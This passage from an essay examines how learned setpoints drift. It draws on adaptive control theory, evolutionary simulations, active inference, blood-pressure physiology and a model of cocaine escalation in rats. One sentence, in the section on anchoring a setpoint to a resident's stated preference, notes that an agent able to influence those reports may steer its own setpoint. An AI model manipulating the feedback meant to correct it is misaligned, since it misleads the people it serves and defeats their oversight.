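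| Drive | 1.49 | 1.47 |
| Correction per step | 0.200 | 0.196 |
| Internal state, measured from the start | 0.4 | 39.6 |

The drifting agent does slightly better by its own measure, the gap between its internal state and its setpoint, because the setpoint moves a little toward the state at each step. Its effort also looks normal. It pushes back with 0.196 per step, compared with 0.200 for the agent with a specified setpoint. This difference of 0.004 per step, accumulated over 10,000 steps, accounts for all of the drift.

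By the end, the drifting agent's squared deviation from the original setpoint is about 1,570. Someone who recorded the setpoint, or compared the internal state with an outside standard such as a healthy body weight, would see the problem long before then, but a log of drives or homeostatic rewards would not reveal it. The telescoping bound does not protect against the drift either, since it holds at every level.

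The model deliberately leaves out the physical limits of a real body or machine. A house 39 degrees too warm, for example, would lose heat fast enough to oppose the push. Any such force that depends on the level itself would break the symmetry and eventually stop the drift. But the surroundings would determine the level where it stops, which may be far from the useful one.

### Parameter drift in adaptive control

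Control engineers met a similar problem decades ago. An adaptive controller adjusts its own parameters while it runs. For example, if an aircraft is heavier than expected, the controller may change how strongly it responds to errors. By the end of the 1970s, theorists had proved that several such controllers were stable if the designer knew certain facts about the controlled system's structure. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983) examined what happens when the system also has fast dynamics that the designer's model leaves out, and when small disturbances affect its output.

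In one simulation, the controller had to hold the output constant while a small, regular oscillation disturbed it. The output appeared to settle into a steady ripple, but one of the controller's parameters kept drifting until the controller became unstable. A constant disturbance produced the same pattern, with the output settled at a steady error for a long time while the parameter grew. Rohrs and colleagues found no frequency of disturbance at which the algorithms they analyzed could counter the drift.

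The parameters drift because a push in one direction accumulates, as in the two-variable model. The controller changes each parameter at a rate equal to the output error times a signal from the system. If a disturbance makes the error oscillate as a·sin(ωt) and the signal as c·sin(ωt), their product is ac·sin²(ωt), which is never negative and averages ac/2. The parameter therefore climbs by about ac/2 per unit of time for as long as the disturbance lasts. Making the disturbance smaller only delays the failure. Halving the disturbance halves both a and c, so the drift becomes four times slower. This fits the finding that the time to instability varies inversely with the square of the disturbance left in the output.

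In a note on the published version, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), the editor wrote that the paper had "spurred much discussion" among control researchers for years. The problem still matters in practice. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026), a survey of neural-network controllers, warns that network weights can drift to very large values when the input signals lack persistent excitation.

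Persistent excitation means that the signals keep varying enough to reveal the parameters. A driver who holds a steady speed on a flat road learns almost nothing about how heavy the car is, because a light car and a heavy one behave alike. Speeding up and braking would reveal the difference. For a single signal w, the formal condition is that some window length T and some positive number γ exist such that, for every starting time t,

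∫ w(τ)² dτ ≥ γ, taken from t to t + T

With several signals, the same must hold for every weighted combination of them, so that every direction in parameter space can be estimated. *Decentralized Adaptive Control for Collaborative Manipulation of Rigid Bodies* (2020) points out that there is no simple test for which commands meet this condition in a nonlinear system. In practice, engineers use commands that contain many frequencies.

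A controller that works well tends to remove the variation it needs to learn from. *Performance-based Adaptation Termination for Preventing Parameter Drift in Adaptive Vibration Suppression* (2026) describes this problem in machines that damp vibration. Once the damping succeeds, the excitation may fall sharply, and the parameters can drift. A homeostatic agent that holds its internal state close to its setpoint has much the same problem.

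More excitation would not help the two-variable agent. A car has a true weight that the right maneuver will reveal, but the agent's observations contain no information about a right level, because its internal state and setpoint move together and behave the same way at every level. Perturbing the internal state more strongly would only make the random steps larger. The robots in *Decentralized Adaptive Control* are a closer parallel. Several of them carry one object, and many combinations of individual forces give the same total force. Even a richly varied command guarantees only that the average of their parameter errors goes to zero, which leaves the individual errors undetermined.

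Rohrs and colleagues' controllers eventually became unstable, which was impossible to miss. The two-variable agent, by contrast, regulates equally well at 0 and at 40, so its drift never causes an obvious failure of this kind.

### Anchors and bounds

Engineers have two standard remedies, and both carry over to setpoints. A leakage term adds a weak pull toward a chosen value. The best-known version is the sigma-modification of Ioannou and Kokotovic, which pulls each parameter toward zero. For a setpoint, the natural choice is to pull toward the original value s₀, as an anchor:

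sₜ₊₁ = sₜ + α(hₜ − sₜ) + λ(s₀ − sₜ)

The eigenvalue of 1 now falls just below 1, and the drift has a limit. Under a constant push, the gap settles at d/k, and the setpoint stops where the anchor's pull balances its learning:

final shift = (α/λ) × (d/k)

With an anchor strength of λ = 0.001 and the push of 0.2, the shift levels off at 10 × 0.4, or 4, instead of reaching 39 and continuing to rise. The spread from random wandering also stops growing, at about 0.4. Khan's simulated animals had an anchor of this strength.

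However, an anchor also resists changes the designer wants. Suppose a need really rises by 10, and something outside the agent holds its internal state at the new level. A setpoint without an anchor would eventually rise by the full 10, but an anchored one would rise by less.

| Anchor strength λ | Final shift under a push of 0.2 | Response to a real change of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 10 |
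| 0.001 | 4 | 9.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.4 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.9 |

An anchor a tenth as strong as the learning rate removes most of the drift and reduces the response by only 9%. But the shift of 4 is still ten times the error of an agent with a specified setpoint, and it grows in proportion to the push. The designer also can't work out the remaining error without knowing how far the true need lies from s₀. *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control* (2024) criticizes sigma-modification in general for the same problem, because the leftover error depends on the unknown parameter and so can't be known in advance. It also criticizes the method for poor behavior while the system is settling.

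A variant called e-modification makes the leak proportional to the size of the current error. The leak fades as the error does, so it does not stop a well-excited controller from finding the right parameters. It is a poor choice for a setpoint, because a drifting agent's gap is small and so the leak is weak too. With a leak of 0.001 times the gap and no noise, the pull and the learning both shrink as the gap does. Any constant push would then eventually carry the setpoint 10 units, and a weaker push would only take longer.

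The other standard remedy is projection, which stops a parameter at the edge of an allowed range. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues used a smooth form of projection to prove that an adaptive controller can tolerate unmodeled dynamics if sensors can measure the system's whole state. In *Adaptive Pressure Control for Use in Variable-Thrust Rocket Development* (2017), projection prevented drift in experiments with a pressure controller.

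The range is hard to choose. The rocket study found no well-defined procedure for choosing it, but mentions first running the controller without projection to see how far its parameters move. That approach would fail badly for the two-variable agent, because its setpoint has no natural range and a longer trial would give a wider one.

A bound also does nothing until the setpoint reaches it. If the designer lets the setpoint move 2 units either way, the push of 0.2 takes it to the bound in about 500 steps and keeps it there. A designer should therefore choose only bounds where the agent could acceptably stay permanently. Such bounds are easier to find for body temperature than for wealth or approval.

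A third possibility is to stop the adaptation. *Performance-based Adaptation Termination* proposes this for vibration control, where it requires no changes to the update rule. Monitoring vibration makes sense because it is what the engineer wants to reduce. If a homeostatic agent stopped adapting when its drive was small, the setpoint might freeze almost at once, since the drive is small from the beginning.

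A better remedy is to use evidence that does not come from the agent's own regulation. Suppose that at each step the setpoint still follows the agent's internal state but also moves a fraction β of the way toward a resident's stated preference. The mathematics is the same as for the anchor, with β in place of λ, but the pull is now toward a level that changes with the resident's needs, so the designer can make it strong without making the setpoint rigid. This works only if the agent can't influence what the resident reports, and an agent that can may steer its setpoint on purpose.

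### Evolved goals that selection stops checking

Setpoints chosen by an outside search can also drift. The search keeps the setpoint s with the highest J, the designer's measure of success. If agents come to do equally well whatever their setpoint is, the search doesn't filter out random changes to s, and they accumulate.

Ackley and Littman built a world in which this could happen, in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (1991). Their simulated animals looked for plants and avoided carnivores, and each had two small neural networks. The action network chose its movements. It started from inherited weights and changed through learning. The evaluation network judged how good the animal's current situation was. As Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, explain in their reconstruction of that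 world, the evaluation network's weights never changed during an animal's life, so it defined the animal's innate goals. The learning signal was the change in its output from one step to the next:

r = E(now) − E(before)

This has the same form as homeostatic reward, with the evaluation E in place of the negative of the drive.

Ackley and Littman let one successful population run far beyond their original time limit and compared how quickly different genes changed. Genes that matter for survival change slowly, because animals with harmful mutations leave fewer descendants. Early on, the genes that made plants seem good were among the stable ones, because animals had to learn to approach food and could only do so if their evaluation network rewarded it. Later, the genes for approaching plants in the action network became more stable, and the evaluation genes began to change more freely, because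 animals that approached food from birth no longer needed a goal to teach them to do it.

The inherited goal had become partly redundant, so selection did less to preserve it. Some selection could remain, because the action network kept learning throughout life, and an evaluation network that rated plants as bad could train an animal out of a useful instinct. The danger is greatest when the world changes and inborn behavior stops working, because the animals must then learn again from an evaluation network that many generations of mutation may have altered.

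The 1991 study demonstrates the mechanism well but is weak evidence of how common the mechanism is, because the gene comparison comes from a single population. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo note that the study reported no variance estimates, confidence intervals or statistical tests, and left out details needed to repeat it.

Their own version doesn't settle the matter, because hardware constraints limited each run to 2,000 steps, which gave evolution little time to produce good instincts, let alone make the inherited goals redundant. Across 4,000 runs of each design, populations of neural-network agents with both evolution and learning survived for 1,075 steps on average, against 1,015 with learning alone. Populations with evolution alone lasted 837 steps, fewer than the 905 of populations whose random weights never changed.

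A designer who searches for setpoints in simulation should expect something similar if the search also improves the agents' starting behavior. The search can keep a setpoint from drifting by regularly testing agents in conditions where their starting behavior fails and they must relearn from their homeostatic reward, so that a bad setpoint lowers J again.

### Agents that come to prefer what they have seen

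The clearest experiments on preferences that follow experience come from active inference, a theory associated with Karl Friston. An active-inference agent has a model of its world and acts both to reduce its uncertainty and to bring about the states it expects to be in. It prefers the states to which it assigns a high prior probability. In *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning* (Sajid, Tigas and colleagues, 2021), agents learned these probabilities from the states they encountered, without any reward.

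The agent learns its preferences by counting how often it encounters each category of state. Every category starts with a count of 1, so the agent has no preferences at first. After each episode, the agent adds a fixed amount to a category's count for each encounter with it. Its preference for a category is that category's share of the total. If there are two categories and the agent adds 1 for each encounter, ten encounters with the first give counts of 11 and 1, and a preference of 92% for the first. The agent then uses these preferences to plan its next episode, which affects what it encounters.

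Pólya's urn, a classic probability puzzle, shows where such a loop can lead. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two identical rooms, with chances proportional to its counts, and adds 1 to the count of the room it enters. Its preference eventually settles, because each new visit changes the shares less than the one before, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0% and 100%. Unlike the two-variable agent, which never stops drifting, this one stops at a level that its early random choices largely determine. Sajid and colleagues' agents plan their routes instead of choosing at random, so the urn is only a rough guide to their behavior.

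The first test removed the rewards from FrozenLake, a grid of tiles where an agent normally gains reward for reaching a goal and is penalized for falling into holes. The agents instead learned preferences over 50 episodes. When the map never changed, they confined themselves to a small part of it and grew more confident that they preferred what they found there.

Agents that learned preferences over states explored most when the map changed every 20 steps. When it changed at every step, they went back to satisfying their preferences and headed straight for one of two locations, whatever the map looked like. So more varied experience did not reliably keep their preferences from narrowing. A second group learned preferences over kinds of tile instead. Some came to favor a special tile, but neutral tiles covered most of the map, which biased the learned preferences toward neutral tiles.

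The second test, TileWorld, was a small three-dimensional room with colored floor tiles and gray walls. Both kinds of agent developed a strong preference for looking at the walls, and agents that started beside a wall tended to stay there. Sajid and colleagues attribute this partly to how fast the preference for gray walls built up and to how few distinct states the room contained. The agents had no reward to exploit and had not been told that walls were good. They saw walls often, came to expect them, and acted to see more of them.

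The comparison with a homeostatic agent is limited because nothing in either world could hurt the agents. They had no energy to run out of, so preferring walls did them no harm. An agent with the same learning rule and a body to maintain might starve in front of the wall, or hunger might force it to move and give it different experiences to learn from. The experiments don't show which effect would be stronger.

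When Sajid and colleagues removed accumulated counts, which works somewhat like leakage, the agents kept exploring. They didn't get stuck, but they also didn't settle on anything, including a preference that a designer might want. Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that without a specified reward, a designer lacks the one clear way to tell the agent what to do, and they advise against using the method where control matters, as in autonomous vehicles. If someone did use it there, they write, the preferences would have to be precise and learned under supervision.

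## Allostasis: how bodies change the levels they defend

A setpoint can move without anything having gone wrong. Blood pressure rises during exercise, for example, and the body then resists attempts to lower it to its resting value. Physiologists disagree about how to describe this. Some think the setpoint moves, some think it stays fixed and the body anticipates well, and some doubt that the body has a setpoint at all. These descriptions differ on where drift could occur.

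### Stability through change

The neuroscientist Peter Sterling and the biologist Joseph Eyer coined the word "allostasis", or "stability through change", in 1988 for the idea that "parameters vary, and variation anticipates demand". Sterling describes its origins in a chapter of Schulkin's *Allostasis, Homeostasis, and the Costs of Physiological Adaptation* (2004). While canvassing door to door in Black neighborhoods of Cleveland in the mid-1960s, he noticed that many people who answered had sagging faces or walked with a crutch after a stroke. Eyer had evidence that stroke, heart disease and high blood pressure accompany unemployment, segregation, divorce and other social disruption. The two came to think that the brain raises blood pressure in response to a person's circumstances, so high pressure need not mean that some organ has failed.

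Sterling's main evidence is a 24-hour record of one healthy adult's blood pressure. The pressure stayed around 110/70 for two hours, fell to 80/50 when the subject dozed off in a lecture, and jumped to 150/70 when someone pricked him with a pin. It reached 170/90 during sex and fell to 55/30 for an hour of sleep. It spent about as much time far below its most common value as above it. Sterling concludes that 110/70 is the pressure the body most often needs, not a setpoint it defends.

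The record rules out a single, tightly held level, but not a setpoint that moves with activity, which would produce the same trace. Sterling calls this alternative rheostasis and concedes that it might seem to fit fever, but prefers to say that even in fever the temperature is responding to signals about what the body needs. Allostasis was therefore originally a theory about prediction, and the moving setpoint is a later and looser reading of it.

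The argument for prediction is efficiency. Muscles use about 1.2 liters of blood a minute at rest and about 22 at peak effort. The heart can't supply all of the extra blood, so the body diverts some from the kidneys and gut, whose shares of the blood supply each fall from about 20% to 1%. This would be impossible if each organ defended a constant flow. Sterling (2012), in *Allostasis*, adds that correcting errors is wasteful when the brain can prevent them. An animal that moves somewhere warm before it gets cold saves the energy it would have used to shiver.

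### Anticipation with a fixed setpoint

Preventing errors and changing the defended level are separate abilities, as Keramati and Gutkin's ethanol simulation showed. In a related simulation that Yoshida and colleagues reproduce, a bell warned an animal of coming cold. The animal could shiver or not when nothing was happening, when the bell rang, and when the cold arrived. Before learning, its temperature regularly fell below normal. After learning, it shivered at the bell but not while nothing was happening, and its long-run temperature stayed near the original setpoint of about 35.5 degrees.

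Keramati and Gutkin also worked out how much the animal should warm itself in advance. Suppose the cold will lower its temperature by l degrees, and it first raises its temperature by k. With a squared drive, the discounted reward for warming up, being chilled and returning to normal is

−k² + γ[k² − (l − k)²] + γ²(l − k)² = −(1 − γ)[k² + γ(l − k)²]

The total is highest when k = γl/(1 + γ), which is just under l/2 when γ is close to 1. If the cold will lower the animal's temperature by 2 degrees, the animal does best to warm itself by about 1 degree beforehand. Its temperature then rises from 35.5 to 36.5 and falls to 34.5, instead of falling straight to 33.5, and these two small deviations reduce the total less than one large one would. If γ is exactly 1, the total is zero for every k and the animal has no reason to prepare.

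While the bell is ringing, the animal behaves as if its setpoint had risen to 36.5, even though the setpoint is fixed. If a draft cooled it, it would warm itself back to 36.5. But once the bell stops predicting cold, the animal has a reason to stop warming itself in advance, because the extra warmth is a deviation from its setpoint. It would have no such reason if the setpoint had risen. In the ethanol experiment that Keramati and Gutkin modeled, the anticipatory warming weakened after four sessions in which the cue came without the drug.

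Keramati and Gutkin propose an experiment to separate their theory from allostasis. They predict that an animal warned of cold can learn to press a lever for warmth, whereas on their reading allostasis allows only reflexes such as shivering. But Sterling's example of an animal walking to a warmer place is more than a reflex, so the experiment would not distinguish the two theories.

### How the blood pressure reflex resets

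Blood pressure offers better evidence that the defended level can change. Baroreceptors, which are nerve endings in the walls of the aorta and the neck arteries, fire faster as pressure stretches the artery. The brain responds by slowing the heart and relaxing blood vessels, which lowers the pressure. When pressure falls, this loop, called the baroreflex, works in the other direction.

The review *A century of exercise physiology* reports that during exercise, the whole curve relating pressure to the reflex's response shifts toward higher pressures, while its steepest slope stays the same. *Cardiovascular Reflexes Activity and Their Interaction during Exercise* describes a direct test in which researchers used drugs to hold people's blood pressure at its resting value during handgrip exercise. Activity in the sympathetic nerves, which raise blood pressure, was three times as high as during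 the same kind of exercise without the drugs. The resting pressure had become too low, and the body was working hard to raise it.

Even so, the higher blood pressure may only be a means to something that stays fixed. Sterling compares blood pressure to the water pressure in a shower, which matters because it determines the flow. Similarly, a heating system may raise its radiators' target temperature on a cold day to keep a room at 20 degrees. A designer could let an agent adjust its intermediate targets while keeping the final one specified. If an intermediate target drifted, the agent would then miss its final target, and the drift could be detected.

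When blood pressure stays high, the baroreceptors themselves adapt. Dorward and colleagues (1982) raised or lowered the resting pressure of rabbits and used balloons around the aorta and the main vein to test the receptors at each new level. Within 15 minutes, the pressure at which the receptors began to fire had moved in the same direction as the resting pressure, while their sensitivity above that threshold had not changed. The shift was reversible and was the same whether the researchers used drugs or changed blood volume. At every resting level, heart rate responded normally to moderate pressure changes lasting about 30 seconds or less, but the response was considerably smaller after changes lasting 15 minutes or more. Dorward and colleagues say the reflex has a "floating" setpoint that the prevailing pressure determines.

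When blood pressure rises, the pressure at which baroreceptors start firing rises by only part of that increase. *Rapid Baroreceptor Resetting in Chronic Hypertension* (1991) compared normal rabbits with rabbits that had chronic high blood pressure caused by a wrapped kidney. The researchers isolated a section of neck artery, held it at a higher pressure for 10 to 15 minutes, and measured how far the firing threshold rose relative to the increase in pressure.

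| | Normal rabbits | Hypertensive rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| Usual pressure (mm Hg) | 85 | 127 |
| Firing threshold (mm Hg) | 55 | 78 |
| Share followed after a rise of 30 | 39% | 14% |
| Share followed after a rise of 60 | 33% | 9% |

A rise of 60 therefore moved the threshold by about 20 in normal rabbits and about 5 in hypertensive ones. The long-run shift was larger. The two groups' usual pressures differ by 42 and their thresholds by 23, which suggests that the receptors had followed about 55% of the chronic rise, though the comparison is rough because it is between different animals. *Rapid Baroreceptor Resetting* also found that when the pressure was lowered, the thresholds in both groups followed about a third of the fall. That is encouraging for treatment, because a hypertensive animal's receptors start to adapt to a healthier pressure within minutes.

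The size of the share matters a great deal. Suppose a steady influence d pushes pressure up, the reflex corrects a fraction k of the gap between pressure and setpoint, and the setpoint follows a share ρ of any rise. Pressure then comes to rest at

final rise = d / (k(1 − ρ))

The rise is d/k with no resetting and 2.2 times as large when ρ is 55%. It grows without limit as ρ approaches 1, and at exactly 1 the reflex is equivalent to the drifting agent whose setpoint was a running average of its own state. Because the rabbits' resetting is incomplete, their setpoint stays anchored, but the reflex limits the rise less than it would with no resetting.

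All of these measurements concern the sensor. If a sensor has adapted by c, so that it reads h − c when the true value is h, the gap that the controller acts on is

s − (h − c) = (s + c) − h

This is the gap a perfect sensor would report if the setpoint were c higher. Specifying the setpoint does not prevent this. A thermostat fixed at 20 degrees will keep a house at 22 if its thermometer starts reading 2 degrees low.

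### What holds pressure over months

If the baroreceptors adapt to the prevailing pressure, something else may have to set the average over months. The review *Silent Effects of High Salt* describes how sustained high pressure becomes the receptors' new baseline, after which they respond less to it. According to *Neural set point for the control of arterial pressure*, cutting the receptors' nerves makes pressure fluctuate more but raises the mean for only a few days. The physiologist Arthur Guyton and colleagues concluded that the kidneys control pressure in the long run and that the baroreflex only smooths out brief changes.

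Some researchers think this goes too far. *Arterial Baroreceptor Reflex Counteracts Long-Term Blood Pressure Increase in the Rat Model* points out that even if mean pressure recovers after the nerves are gone, the nerves may still have helped control it. *A computational analysis of the long-term regulation of arterial pressure* presents a model in which stiffening of the large arteries is enough to produce the age-related rise in pressure, even with normal kidneys. In that model, the receptors adapt but still influence long-run pressure.

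The kidneys' role depends on salt. Over time, the body has to excrete as much sodium as it takes in, and the kidneys excrete more when blood pressure is higher. As *Chronic blood pressure control* (2012) explains, pressure therefore reaches the level at which the two amounts match. Here is a simplified version with invented numbers, where P is blood pressure:

sodium excreted per day = 10 × (P − 85)

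Someone who eats 150 units of sodium a day settles at a blood pressure of 100. If a drug briefly raises the pressure to 110, the kidneys excrete 250 units a day, and the body loses salt and water until the pressure falls back to 100. No part of the body stores that number, although the body appears to defend it as a setpoint. The pressure returns to 100 because that is where the kidneys excrete as much sodium as the person eats. Physiologists use the term settling point for a level that results from a balance of opposing flows.

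Unlike a setpoint, a settling point moves when intake or the condition of the body changes. If the same person starts eating 200 units of sodium a day, pressure settles at 105. If kidney damage raises the 85 in the formula to 105, pressure settles at 120 on the old diet. The body has learned nothing in either case. Similarly, a person who starts to eat more gains weight until the heavier body burns as much energy as it takes in, and then stays at that weight.

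Keramati and Gutkin reply that one can always rewrite a settling point as the setpoint of some drive. This is correct but obscures the difference. The rewritten setpoint here is 85 plus a tenth of the daily sodium, so it moves with every lasting change in diet. A designer who wanted to keep it fixed would have to control the flows, because there is no stored number to freeze.

### Whether allostasis adds anything

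Critics of allostasis mostly accept that bodies anticipate their needs. *A Copernican Approach to Brain Advancement* reports that they object to Sterling's claim that homeostasis means constancy, because Claude Bernard and Walter Cannon, who founded the field, recognized that bodily functions vary. Some critics, including Mary Dallman and Day, doubt that the word "allostasis" adds any meaning. Researchers increasingly speak of "reactive" and "predictive" homeostasis instead, and these terms cover the shivering animal without a new theory.

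The critics seem right when the task is only to describe a shivering animal, but the choice of theory matters more when a level is wrong and someone has to correct it.

| View | What determines the level | How the level goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive homeostasis | A fixed setpoint, with precautions around it | Bad predictions cause temporary deviations |
| Moving setpoint | A stored level that experience changes | The stored level drifts |
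| Sterling's allostasis | The brain's estimate of what it will need | A mistaken estimate persists |
| Settling point | A balance of flows | The flows change |

Sterling explains common high blood pressure as a lasting mistaken estimate of this kind. The brain keeps expecting to need high pressure, so it makes the kidneys retain salt and water, tightens the blood vessels and increases the appetite for salt. If a drug blocks one of these mechanisms, the others work against it. Sterling would rather reduce the demands on the patient and increase their sense of control, so that the brain lowers its estimate and all the mechanisms relax together.

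A mistaken estimate might also be hard to unlearn. Someone whose blood pressure is always high in case of trouble never finds out whether normal pressure would have been enough. The shivering animal could discover its error because its unneeded warmth registered as a deviation from a fixed setpoint. Without a fixed setpoint, the brain needs other evidence that the precaution was unnecessary.

### The wear of constant adjustment

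That evidence may take the form of damage. Allostatic load, an idea from the neuroscientist Bruce McEwen, is the wear that builds up in a body as it keeps adjusting to demands. *The concept of allostasis in biology and biomedicine* (McEwen and Wingfield, 2003) describes how stress hormones, inflammatory chemicals and activity in the nerves that control the organs rise and fall with the load, and how disease develops if the load stays high for too long.

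McEwen and Wingfield distinguish two kinds of overload. In the first, an animal that needs more energy than it can get enters an emergency mode, in which it drops activities such as breeding until the shortage passes. The second affects animals that have enough food, or more than enough, but live with social conflict. It is common among humans and occurs in some captive animals. Because these animals don't lack energy, this kind of overload triggers no escape response, and only learning or a change in the social structure can relieve it.

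A homeostatic agent's drive can fail to reflect harm for a similar reason. Suppose an agent raises its setpoint from 100 to 130 to prepare for a demand and then holds its internal state at 130. Its drive is zero, however much harm a level of 130 does over the years. The designer could separately penalize time spent away from 100, but would have to know that 100 is the healthy level, and a designer who knew that would have less need for a learned setpoint. It may be easier to measure the damage directly, as a doctor does when checking a patient's arteries as well as their blood pressure.

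### A test with simulated animals

The clearest comparison of fixed and moving setpoints in artificial agents is Khan's simulation of animals that share a food supply. It included the two kinds of agent described earlier and a third kind. Each kind had 24 runs of 30,000 steps in each of the three worlds. The food supply was constant in the static world. In the other two it changed every 2,000 steps, by one item in the seasonal world and by three in the extreme world.

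Khan's homeostatic agents had fixed setpoints, while the allostatic agents lowered their energy setpoint under stress. A third kind, social allostatic agents, also lowered it, and they had a signal modeled on the hormone oxytocin. Friendly contact increased the signal, which made the agents less sensitive to differences in rank and raised the level of stress at which they became aggressive. An agent counted as alive while its energy was above zero.

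| Comparison | Average gain in lifespan | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Allostatic over homeostatic | 13% | 0.3% to 26% |
| Social allostatic over allostatic | 19% | 7% to 31% |
| Social allostatic over homeostatic | 29% | 18% to 40% |

Homeostatic and allostatic agents survived about equally well when food was constant, as expected if movable setpoints help mainly when needs or resources change.

The social agents' additional gain is larger and more certain than the gain from moving the energy setpoint, but it comes from a different mechanism. Both kinds of allostatic agent had the same rule for that setpoint, and the social agents could also calm down through company. A group that fights less may well live longer whatever its members' energy setpoints are. Even the 13% may partly reflect group life, because the figure averages over all six animals. When food is scarce, an animal that seeks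 less of it leaves more for the rest, a benefit that a lone agent with the same rule would not get.

Khan also measured how varied the energy setpoint was over time, using entropy, which is low when a quantity keeps taking the same few values. In the extreme world, the allostatic agents' entropy fell from 4.4 bits in the first 5,000 steps to about 2.3 later. Khan takes this as a sign that they had found a stable arrangement that suited the changing food supply. But a setpoint stuck at its lower limit of 0.5 would also have low entropy, and Khan doesn't report the average setpoint, which would distinguish these two cases. The social agents' stress threshold is even harder to interpret, because its average in the extreme world was 0.449, but its formula can't produce a value below 0.5.

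The conditions also favored moving setpoints in other ways. The setpoints moved partly in response to the food and company in view, which was information from outside the agents' own regulation, and hard limits and an anchor kept them from moving far. Adjusting them also used no energy, which Khan calls a critical limitation and plans to change in later versions. If each adjustment used energy, the allostatic agents' advantage would shrink, and it might disappear in the static world, where it was already small.

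## Escalating cocaine use in rats as a rising setpoint

Khan's simulated animals lowered their setpoint when food was scarce. In one account of addiction, the setpoint instead rises because the animal keeps reaching it. Keramati and colleagues built the most detailed model of this process to explain why rats with long daily access to cocaine take more and more of it.

### How the loop works

The simulated rat regulates an internal variable, h, that cocaine raises. Keramati and colleagues suggest that h may correspond in a real rat to activity in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the brain's reward system where cocaine increases dopamine. An infusion raises h quickly, and h then falls as the body clears the drug. While h is below its setpoint, an infusion brings it closer and so earns homeostatic reward. The simulated rat learns what its lever does and plans its presses accordingly.

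Each infusion also raises the setpoint slightly, by an amount that depends on the dose, and the setpoint slowly falls again when the agent goes without cocaine. It normally starts at its lower limit of 100 and cannot go above 200. Without cocaine h is 0, so the agent begins every session with a large deficit.

Keeping h at a higher setpoint takes more cocaine because the body clears a fixed share of the drug per minute. If that share were 2%, holding h at 100 would take 2 units a minute and holding it at 200 would take 4. The extra infusions then raise the setpoint faster, which leads to still more infusions, until the setpoint reaches its upper limit. Keramati and colleagues impose the limits because no biological quantity can grow forever. The end of escalation is therefore built into the model as an assumption, and the model doesn't explain why it happens.

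Old-setpoint scoring computes the reward for an infusion by comparing h before and after it with the same setpoint, so it never penalizes the agent for a rise in the setpoint. With a squared drive, a rise in the setpoint from 100 to 200 increases the drug-free agent's drive from 10,000 to 40,000. Current-setpoint scoring would subtract that 30,000 from the agent's reward as the setpoint rose, and a far-sighted agent might take less cocaine as a result. Under old-setpoint scoring, the larger deficit only makes cocaine more rewarding. A dose that takes h from 0 to 20 earns a reward of 3,600 when the setpoint is 100 and 7,600 when it is 200.

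### One hour a day or six

In experiments published in 1998 and 1999, Serge Ahmed and George Koob let rats press a lever for intravenous cocaine for either one hour or six hours a day. The one-hour rats kept their intake low and stable. The six-hour rats increased theirs over the following days to a level that Keramati and colleagues give as 200% greater, which literally means three times as much. In *Addiction is a Reward Deficit and Stress Surfeit Disorder*, Koob (2013) reports that in tests after escalation, the six-hour rats took almost twice as much at every dose. This smaller figure fits the model better, because doubling the setpoint roughly doubles the cocaine needed to hold it.

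In the simulation, a one-hour session raises the setpoint so little that it recovers fully in the other 23 hours. After a six-hour session, the remaining 18 hours are not enough for full recovery, so each day starts from a higher setpoint than the last. The simulated agents escalate with 6 or 12 hours of access but not with 1 or 3, and at 3 hours the daily rise and recovery cancel out. Real rats also have a minimum session length below which they don't escalate.

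A simplified version shows where such a threshold comes from. Suppose the setpoint rises at one constant rate during access and falls at another the rest of the time. If 3 hours of rising cancel 21 hours of falling, it must rise seven times as fast as it falls. Counting the fall as 1 unit an hour gives these daily changes:

| Daily access | Rise | Fall | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 7 | 23 | −16, unless already at the lower limit |
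| 3 hours | 21 | 21 | 0 |
| 6 hours | 42 | 18 | +24 |
| 12 hours | 84 | 12 | +72 |

With three hours of access to cocaine a day, the setpoint stays wherever it already is, much like the common level of the drifting agent in the two-variable model. Keramati and colleagues therefore predict that this schedule would keep escalated rats at their high intake but would not cause escalation in rats that had been getting one hour a day.

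The model also reproduces the decline in intake when experimenters shorten access again. Rats whose intake had escalated gradually took less cocaine when limited to one hour a day, and their intake fell faster once they had only an hour a week. Both groups of rats also pressed less often when each infusion was larger, which kept their hourly total roughly constant, as expected if they were defending a particular level of the drug.

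Punishment separated the groups more sharply. When each infusion came with an electric shock, both groups soon pressed much less. After the shocks stopped, the six-hour rats returned to their old rate within 45 minutes, while the one-hour rats still held back three sessions later. In the simulation, agents with a high setpoint have a large enough deficit to risk an occasional press, so they learn that the shocks have ended, while many of the others never try. Persistence under punishment can also arise without a rising setpoint. *A neurocomputational model for cocaine addiction* (2009) matches such experiments with a learner whose basal reward threshold rises after long drug exposure.

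Most of the data came from Ahmed's group, and Ahmed co-authored the model. Other laboratories have reported the same escalation, though a small minority of experiments did not find it.

### Two tests and several untested predictions

Keramati and colleagues checked two of the model's predictions in rats. One concerns the critical dose, the smallest dose for which a rat will press the lever. An agent with a high setpoint has a large deficit, so it will press even for a weak dose. It also needs more infusions to hold its higher level. Rats with a low critical dose should therefore have a high maximum infusion rate, the fastest rate they reach at any dose. Earlier data from 17 rats showed this inverse correlation (p < 0.01).

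The correlation is hard to explain if rats differ only in their sensitivity to cocaine. A rat half as sensitive would respond to a dose of 2 the way another rat responds to a dose of 1, so its critical dose would be higher but its maximum rate would be the same. *Animal Models of Nicotine Exposure*, a review, similarly argues that a change in sensitivity can't easily explain how escalation raises intake. But some other trait could produce the correlation. A rat that found cocaine more attractive might also work for weaker doses and take more.

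The second prediction is about what makes a rat press again. In three earlier models, by Tsibulsky and Norman (1999), Ahmed and Koob (2005) and Newlin and colleagues (2012), the animal presses as soon as its level drops below the setpoint. Keramati and colleagues' agent instead tries to keep its level close to the setpoint on average, so it waits until the level is some way below the setpoint before pressing.

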